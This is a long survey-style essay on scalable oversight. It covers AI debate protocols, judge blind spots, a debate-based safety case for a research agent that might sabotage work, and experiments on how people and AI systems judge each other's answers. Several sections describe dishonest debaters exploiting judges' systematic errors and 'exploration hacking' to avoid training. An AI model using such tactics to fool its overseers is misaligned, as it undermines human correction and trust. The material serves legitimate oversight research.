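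If the prover is honest and all 100 claims are true, a dishonest estimator could give the same 99 percent for each. Every estimate would be only one percentage point too low, which a judge would struggle to detect. The guarantee therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not make a large difference to the conclusion. An argument that requires only 60 of its 100 claims to be true is stable, because its conclusion remains almost certain when each claim is estimated at 99 percent.

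For claims with stable arguments, the paper proves that an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. This is progress on obfuscated arguments, but the honest prover now has to find a stable argument, and nobody has shown that most important truths have one. A long proof in which every step is essential seems unlikely to be stable. Proving that a good strategy for the estimator exists also doesn't show how to get a model to learn it in practice.

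### The judge as the unchecked monitor

In all these protocols, each debater has an opponent looking for its mistakes, but the judge does not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Judges may also dislike the rule that refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice refutes the misleading one, the judge may still side with Bob. The theory implies that debate can work well with imperfect judges if their ability is above some threshold, but it can't show whether people are above that threshold.

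Debate also makes the outcome of the whole dispute depend on one judgment. If the head of claims makes a random mistake on one step in 20, she will give the wrong verdict in about one debate in 20. A majority vote of three such judges would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent.

Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous. Suppose the judge evaluates 99 percent of steps correctly but always accepts a particular kind of misleading medical bill. If Alice is dishonest and knows this, she can put the falsehood in such a bill. Bob will point the judge to it, but the judge will still rule for Alice. An average accuracy of 99 percent doesn't prevent this, because Alice chooses which step is false.

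Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examined this kind of judge exploitation, or judge hacking, in recursive debates, which split a question into smaller and smaller parts. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues mainly argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, so the important measure is how a judge performs on the worst claims a debater could steer the debate towards. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

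Diversity among judges matters more than their number. If three judges each have a different blind spot, no single misleading argument will fool more than one of them, and the majority will be right. If all three share a blind spot, their errors are correlated, and adding similar judges won't help. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single judge. If each judge independently has a 40 percent chance of being right about a popular misconception, a jury of three will be right 35 percent of the time and a jury of seven 29 percent.

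Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to build such a jury, including whether the judges should discuss the case, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues made a first attempt to answer these questions and found that enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven gave no reliable benefit. A longer debate may also help a weak judge, since an extra rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

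A jury spreads the final decision over more people, but the regress remains, because somebody has to choose the jurors and find out which blind spots they share. Planted tests could reveal kinds of falsehood that fool most jurors, but only the kinds somebody thought to test, and a capable debater might discover others.

### Questioning a single model

Most people who use AI have one model's answer and no opponent to attack it, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can verify such an answer by questioning the model, without seeing how it works inside.

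Zhang and colleagues have the person check the content of the argument rather than rely only on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not describe how it reached its answer. The person requests details and checks them one at a time. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the rounds run out before then.

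Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, even if the model adapts its answers to deceive the person, provided certain conditions hold. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay the same throughout. There must also be known limits on how often each check would let a false claim pass, whatever the model replies, and on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. To have a good chance of accepting a true claim, the person also needs a model that answers adequately and enough rounds to reach the threshold.

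One of their examples is a conference schedule that the model has labelled conflict-free. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 5 percent chance of finding the conflict, so the organiser would need 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5 percent. If each check also had a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing a sound schedule, she would accept a sound schedule only 55 percent of the time. She would do better to check all 20 requirements once.

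Random checks work much better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues mention a test for the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The checker applies the calculation to a random list of numbers instead of redoing the whole multiplication, and a wrong product fails at least half the time. Five such checks leave about a 3 percent chance of accepting a wrong product. If each check still has a 1 percent chance of a mistake, a correct product passes all five 95 percent of the time.

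Breaking an argument into small pieces therefore works only if the pieces are easier to check and a false claim has a substantial chance of failing each check. Many everyday questions offer no such test. Unlike most debate theorists, Zhang and colleagues allow for the person's mistakes, but their proof takes the rate of mistakes as given. Someone still has to measure that rate, and their simulations used a second AI model in place of the person.

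### What a safety case would have to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The argument would need evidence for several assumptions:

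- Training has made the agent good at debate. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could fail, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to a debater that goes back to lying.
- The debaters have explored the strategies that matter. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never gets the chance to reward or discourage them. An online summary of *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls this exploration hacking and lists a solution to it among the key assumptions.
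- Doing well at debate means being honest in nearly all cases. The protocol would have to withstand obfuscated arguments, and the judges could not have systematic weaknesses that the debaters can exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a narrower requirement, which is whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers better than consultancy does on questions with an answer key.
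- The agent stays honest once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it during this period, which would require a continuing supply of reliable judgments about its current work.
- The setting can tolerate some mistakes. The argument aims to limit how often the agent is dishonest and can't rule out every lie. A company may be able to repeat an experiment after a false result, but it can't undo the theft of a model, so it would need separate security measures against single disastrous acts.

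Some of these assumptions are easier to test than others. A company can measure how often judges reach the right verdict on questions with known answers. Showing that the debaters have explored enough is much harder, because the training record contains no examples of strategies a model has never tried.

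## Experiments on how well people and AI systems judge each other's competence

Mutual monitoring helps only if each party can tell when the other is likely to be right. Researchers usually test this on questions with known answers. They measure calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and discrimination, which is having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

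### How people judge an AI system's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

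On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly picked pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

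The gap may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which probably made its confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), but the long ones didn't make them any better at spotting errors.

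The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, using only the ratings in which the two happened to match. Nobody used such a system. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these did not improve. They had chosen the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is enough if the monitor can send it to someone else, but not if the monitor has to correct it without knowing the subject.

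These models are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of length is more likely to last because it comes from how people read.

### Deciding who takes a case

If each party can estimate its own chance of being right and the other's, they can divide the work. Let a(x) be the AI system's estimated chance of being right on case x, and h(x) the person's. The deferral rule is:

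pass case x to the person if a(x) < h(x)

The benefit over using the AI system alone is:

share of cases passed × (person's accuracy on them − AI system's accuracy on them)

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people took over the 14.6 percent of sentences on which the AI system's confidence was 62 percent or lower. People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI system on these sentences, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

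An older experiment, reported in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), tested the rule in both directions on the same 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. It used 449 people recruited online in 2018 and GoogLeNet, an image classifier. One group worked alone, and another could pass any photograph to the classifier after learning its overall accuracy. Participants earned five cents for each correct label, whether it came from them or the classifier.

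The researchers calculated afterwards what the results would have been if the classifier had passed photographs to people. A third group of people labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers used a person's label wherever the classifier's confidence was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7 percent |
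| People who could pass photographs to the classifier | 74.0 percent |
| Classifier alone | 77.0 percent |
| Classifier that passed photographs to people | 87.0 percent |

People who could delegate did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the classifier's 146 human partners improved on the result it achieved alone, and only 3 lowered it.

If every photograph had gone to whichever party would classify it correctly, accuracy would have been 89.9 percent. Both people and the classifier got the other 10.1 percent wrong. Had their errors been independent, that share would have been 6.5 percent, so correlated errors lowered the maximum accuracy that delegation could achieve. Even so, the classifier gained 10 of the 12.9 percentage points available to it by delegating, while people gained about 2 of 18.

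The comparison wasn't quite fair to people, because the researchers gave the classifier a good rule and left participants to invent their own. A second experiment, with 453 people, corrected this. Participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and the researchers advised one group to pass on anything they rated below 4. They followed the advice, raising the share of photographs they passed on from 13 to 34 percent, but their accuracy was only 76.7 percent, compared with 74.8 percent without the advice. When software enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5 percent, about the same as the classifier alone.

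Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the classifier but didn't know which photographs they would get wrong. People's certainty was somewhat related to their accuracy. Without the advice, they were right 87 percent of the time on photographs they kept and rated 4 for certainty, and 43 percent of the time on those they rated 1. But among photographs that fewer than 70 percent of people could label, average certainty had almost no relation to difficulty.

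The classifier's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. Its confidence averaged 76.9 percent, and it was right 77 percent of the time. In a later test with lower-resolution photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54 percent, and people's accuracy was 48 percent. Passing the photographs to people when the classifier's confidence was below 50 percent still gave a combined accuracy of about 63 percent. The researchers found that threshold by trying many on the same results, but any threshold below 95 percent gave higher accuracy than either people or the classifier alone.

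The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), reports the same pattern. Results from Jain and colleagues' fact-checker suggest that letting the AI system defer to people still works with newer models, though the gain was much smaller. The system handed people only about one sentence in seven, and they were only moderately better than it was at judging those sentences.

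### Estimating whether a particular person will be right

The classifier in this experiment estimated its own competence on each photograph but used a single average for people, so it could not distinguish a partner who knew a great deal about dogs from one who knew nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI system can judge its own competence, but weak evidence that it can judge anyone else's.

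Better estimates of a person's accuracy could improve the combined results a lot. Suppose half of an insurer's claims are repair bills and half are medical bills. An AI system is right on 80 percent of both, and an analyst is right on 90 percent of the repair bills and 60 percent of the medical bills. Her average is 75 percent, so a system that had only her average would handle every claim itself and get 80 percent right. If it had both figures, it would pass her the repair bills, and total accuracy would rise to 85 percent.

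Computer scientists study such arrangements under the name "learning to defer". A system decides case by case whether to answer or leave the case to a person, depending on how reliable each is likely to be. Jain and colleagues point out that the standard methods treat the person's ability as fixed. That assumption is doubtful because people learn and tire, and the AI system's help can change how well they do. Jain and colleagues also cite work by Ma and colleagues (2023 and 2024) in which prompting people to reflect on their own confidence could help them rely on AI more appropriately.

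An estimate for each person also requires a scored record of that person's work. The insurer might have thousands of investigated claims for assessing its AI system, but only a few dozen for a new analyst, and even fewer for each kind of bill.

### Routing and assistance together

Jain and colleagues also asked whether an AI system could help people with the cases it had passed to them. Such help is awkward because the system passes on cases when its own answers are unreliable. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, so the researchers could show people some parts and hide others. They ran ten experiments, each with a different group of people (about 72 on average), and one group had no help.

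They measured over-reliance by looking at sentences where the AI system's verdict was wrong and asking whether people did worse with its help than without it. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 percent | 61.5 percent |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3 percent | 64.0 percent |
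| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86 percent | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84 percent | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing everything helped the most when the AI system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it made no significant difference overall. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

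People relied too much on the AI system's verdict even when they saw a fairly well-calibrated confidence score beside it, which never exceeded 62 percent for these sentences. Steyvers and colleagues found that honest expressions of doubt improve people's judgment, but the results may differ because their participants were estimating whether the model was right, whereas Jain and colleagues' participants had to reach their own verdict. A person may believe that an answer has only a 60 percent chance of being right and still find it easier to adopt than to research an alternative.

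One group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. They did no better or worse than people without help, whichever verdict was right, and Jain and colleagues think the participants may have ignored the arguments.

The best combination used the AI system's ratings where it was confident and a majority vote of people with search results and evidence elsewhere. The results for all 1,918 sentences were:

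| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1 percent |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6 percent |
| AI system | 87.7 percent |
| AI system, with people rating low-confidence sentences | 89.3 percent |
| The same, with evidence shown to the people | 91.3 percent |

The evidence may not account for all of the last two points. Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings later, and people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some had more practice. In a further round, individuals without help were right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 75.1 percent. Combining their unassisted votes with the AI system's confident ratings gave 90.3 percent accuracy.

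By then, showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits a beginner can therefore mislead the same person later. An organisation that tested this help once, with new staff, could keep using it long after it became harmful.

### The average over many experiments

People and AI systems working together rarely outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread.

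Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever party did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is slightly demanding because luck partly determines which party does better in an experiment, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which one will.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination beat both parties (0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it (−0.54). Two tasks from a single study, with the same kind of participants and the same AI accuracy, illustrate the difference:

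| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

In over 95 percent of the arrangements Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI system. People who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, have little basis for deciding which of the system's verdicts to reject. If this is right, a person's ability to monitor an AI system will tend to decline just as the system overtakes them.

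The latest update found losses again, after they had seemed to fade in studies from 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseers who favour what they already believe, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among those studies. The update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

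The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also measured how the AI system did alone. The results come only from peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems were probably well behind today's best. Arrangements that divided the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI system different subtasks, did better than the rest on both measures. That fits the results on deferral, but the researchers warn that these comparisons between studies can't establish causes.

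AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, selecting the papers and extracting the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI agent built on a different family of models checked a larger sample and mostly agreed with the original agents. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits to measure how many eligible studies the agents missed and how many numbers they got wrong.

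People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

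The combinations seemed to do better where participants received this feedback, but the evidence was tentative. The difference was clearest in experiments where the AI system explained its answers. In these, the combination did worse than the better party without feedback (−0.31), while the estimate with feedback was positive (0.30) but was based on 24 results, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help only if people can find out how reliable they are.

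None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Fügener and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in a later experiment with 289 people. After each photograph, half of the participants saw the classifier's answer and the correct one. This half were right on 54.4 percent of photographs, compared with 53.4 percent for the others, and both groups delegated about 12 percent to the classifier. But participants received no explanations and had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the classifier's answer, so the result doesn't refute Berger and colleagues' account.

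These averages also conceal large differences between arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sort 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five types and question whether findings transfer between them. In one study they mention, a person and an AI system use facial recognition to decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system take reconnaissance photographs on a flying mission.

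### Judging competence without an answer key

Nearly all these figures depend on tasks that are easy to score, such as labelling a photograph or choosing from four exam answers. Even on such tasks, the answer key may contain mistakes. In the fact-checking study, the key came from careful human raters. If some of them were wrong about an obscure sentence and the AI system was right, its correct answer would count as an error.

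Scoring only the final answer also misses part of what a monitor does. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system with the wrong verdict may still have found sound evidence, so someone who uses that evidence isn't necessarily relying too much on the system. They would have liked to score the intermediate steps too. An AI system can also reach nearly the right answer by faulty steps, as the insurer's system did with its figure.

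Applying the deferral rule in ordinary work requires at least a small answer key. Suppose the insurer wants to confirm that its analyst is 11 points more accurate than the AI system on the claims it passes to her. If the insurer fully investigated 100 of those claims, and the analyst's errors were independent of the system's, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. With 280 claims the margin would be about 8 points, small enough to establish that she was better but not by how much. The insurer would have to repeat the measurement whenever the AI system changed or the analyst became noticeably more skilled.

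Competence is even harder to judge on questions about values. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A commenter on their work objected online that people answer differently in different contexts and may later reject their own answers. Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. An AI system that is 62 percent confident about what people value could then be well calibrated against their first reactions but badly calibrated against what they would conclude after discussion.

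## Experiments in which people judge AI arguments

Unlike an analyst deciding whether to trust an AI system's answer, the judge of a debate or consultancy often can't form her own view of the case. She usually knows less than the system and has only its arguments to go on, and the system may be trying to persuade her. Researchers test how well people judge under these conditions by giving them arguments about questions with known answers.

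### The first experiments

In the earliest experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard reading-comprehension questions with one or two turns of debate, and the debates didn't make their answers more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden text with AI debaters, and a review by Carro and colleagues notes that human judges again benefited substantially.

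The consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right only half the time. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy was therefore a fairly weak baseline for debate. Debaters could also use the hidden text to give the judge facts she had no other way of getting. These results did not show whether debate would help when the debaters had no such text and simply knew more than the judge.

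### Debate and consultancy on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 study with 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few laypeople follow closely, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

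One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unviable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account was more believable.

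If most judges already knew the answers, high scores after a debate would be weak evidence that the debate had helped. So the researchers began by asking each participant to choose between two general statements about the topic, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly at the speed of sound. They called people who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for similar numbers of each. Where one group was too large, a script removed some of its responses at random. Having both groups let the researchers count the people a debate corrected as well as those it misled.

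Participants next chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They read a debate or questioned a consultant, then chose and rated again. The consultant was also Claude Opus 4.5, and it defended either the true or the false statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3 percent | 51.3 percent |
| Right after | 57.6 percent | 48.8 percent |
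| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement with debate remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = .028). Most encouragingly, debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected, and it raised confidence the most even though accuracy didn't improve.

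The final score of 57.6 percent is less impressive, because guessing between two statements gives 50 percent and a score from 92 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. The participants started below 50 percent, partly because those with a false general belief tended to choose the false specific statement that matched it. Only 20 percent of this group were right before the debate and 44 percent afterwards, so most still chose the false statement.

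The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the separate results suggest. By a rough calculation from the counts, accuracy improved about 19 points more with debate, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 36 points. But the debate group started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The consultancy group was also less evenly balanced, with 48 grounded and 32 erroneous judges, compared with 47 and 45 for debate. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with an interval from about −6 to 24.

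Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They scored 50.6 percent on the question before the debate and 58.4 percent on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer. However, the corrected p-value for the final score is 1.0, the highest possible, so the score is not reliable evidence that they did better than guessing. The researchers also point out that people who answered the debated question scored almost the same, 57.6 percent. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in favour of the new question to 13 points in favour of the debated one, so most of the benefit could have disappeared.

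People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In the combined data from debates and group discussions, 61.3 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those from people whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent, and only 28 percent of the verdicts met it. An organisation could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest, as in the deferral experiments, but about a quarter of the verdicts it acted on would be wrong.

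### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions, unlike mirror life. They selected 121 difficult claims whose truth experts had checked against scientific articles, and compared debate with consultancy for human judges who held different beliefs about the pandemic. They also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

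Debate helped people there too, but by less than in the 2026 experiment, according to Carro and colleagues, whose judges started from a lower level. The two studies differ in more than the strength of people's beliefs, so the smaller gain isn't enough to show that strong beliefs make people harder to correct. People who already know more about a subject have fewer errors left to correct. Salman Rahman and colleagues also had each person judge more than one debate, so judging one could affect how a participant judged the next.

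### Votes and discussions

The highest human score in Carro and colleagues' study was 65.3 percent, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. It came from weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight. After the judges had given individual verdicts, the researchers formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and combined their verdicts. With simple majority voting, the same groups' score rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

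Both increases were significant, but they mostly come from reading the debate, which every member had done alone. Individual verdicts in the combined data were already 61.3 percent accurate, so voting may have added only a few points. A score based on 72 groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study can't show that a jury of three outperforms one person.

Discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after the debate, which wasn't significant after correction, and was 62 percent after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so anyone who treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would have overestimated the benefit of discussion.

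A further 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told who or what the other members were. One model argued for each statement. The people were right 50.5 percent of the time at the start, 54.3 percent after reading the debate and 57.1 percent after the discussion. None of these changes was significant, so there is no good evidence that adding AI members to a jury helps its human members.

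The AI members did worse after the discussion than they had after reading the debate. The researchers had instructed one model in each group to start from the true general belief and the other from the false one. Models with the true belief improved from 83.7 to 98.8 percent after reading the debate, then fell to 88.4 percent after the discussion. Those with the false belief rose from 22.1 to 32.6 percent, then fell to 24.4. Both kinds of model stated a confidence between 84 and 89 throughout, so the person in the group would not have been able to tell from it that the models had got worse.

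Carro and colleagues also raise the possibility that wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones. Their evidence comes from panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate often gave in during the discussion. Dissenting judges who were right gave up their answer 29 percent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 21 percent of the time, but this difference wasn't significant. The judges who were right had started out more confident, yet they still gave in more often.

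On panels of seven, the figures were 17 percent for judges who were right and 9 percent for those who were wrong. When the panels mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, to 11 and 28 percent, and the reversal was significant. The safer conclusion is that copies of one model tend to go along with the majority, whichever side is right. Requiring the panels of three to agree made this worse, with dissenters giving in 54 percent of the time and accuracy falling from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion did improve the mixed panels of seven, from 58 to 64 percent, but the researchers can't tell whether the mix of models or the mix of personas was responsible.

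### AI models judging the same debates

The researchers showed the same debates to eight AI models. These are the results when the models judged without any assigned belief, with the human result for comparison:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 percent | 96.0 percent | No |
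| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 percent | 91.3 percent | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 percent | 84.9 percent | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 percent | 79.0 percent | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 percent | 90.4 percent | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 percent | 62.8 percent | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 percent | 47.5 percent | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 percent | 58.6 percent | No |

Debate helped people more than it helped any of these models, but people were still not the better judges. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points with debate and still finished 21 points ahead of them. The larger models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon a right answer. The table is therefore weak evidence about how such models would judge questions whose answers they don't know.

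To imitate mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with a true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent with a false one, as if the model tended to defer to whoever was arguing. Debate affected other models differently. For example, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 percent when the model had a false belief.

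These instructions told the models to answer from the assigned belief, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that stuck to a false belief may only have been following the first instruction. The human judges actually held their mistaken beliefs, which makes their corrections more convincing.

The three small models at the bottom of the table were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders, so this weakness does not show in the averages. If an organisation ran each debate only once, the order could affect the result.

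### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

In ordinary use, a person checking an AI system has usually already seen its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied how this affects human overseers in *Confirmation bias*, a pair of experiments from July 2025. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct 75 percent of the time, so anyone who accepted all of them would have scored 75 percent. That is much harder to beat than the 50 percent someone would score by always accepting the answers of a consultant who is wrong half the time.

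In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after chatting with an early OpenAI model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. This half answered 73 percent of questions correctly and the other half 69 percent, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Neither half was more accurate than the AI alone.

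The opposing arguments did seem to help on questions the AI got wrong, where people who had read them were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, by contrast, opposing arguments had no measurable effect, whichever verdict was right. People who read both arguments also gave worse-calibrated probabilities, probably because the others trusted an AI that was usually right.

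Overseers had much better conditions in the second experiment. These overseers were 106 freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before searching. One group also got a list of research questions from GPT-4 that might help reveal its mistakes. This group was right 73 percent of the time, and the other group was right 74 percent of the time.

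After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who had been offered a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more sure of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking those statements may make it look more reliable than it is.

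Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent too, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of them, at 90 and 88 percent, outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two scored only 58 and 50 percent. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer brought both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's accuracy. It also gives some support to *DOCUEVAL*'s rule that reviewers finish their own assessment first, even if the average score wouldn't change.

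Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest, without finding its mistakes. That method stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

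### Tilting a debate with rhetoric

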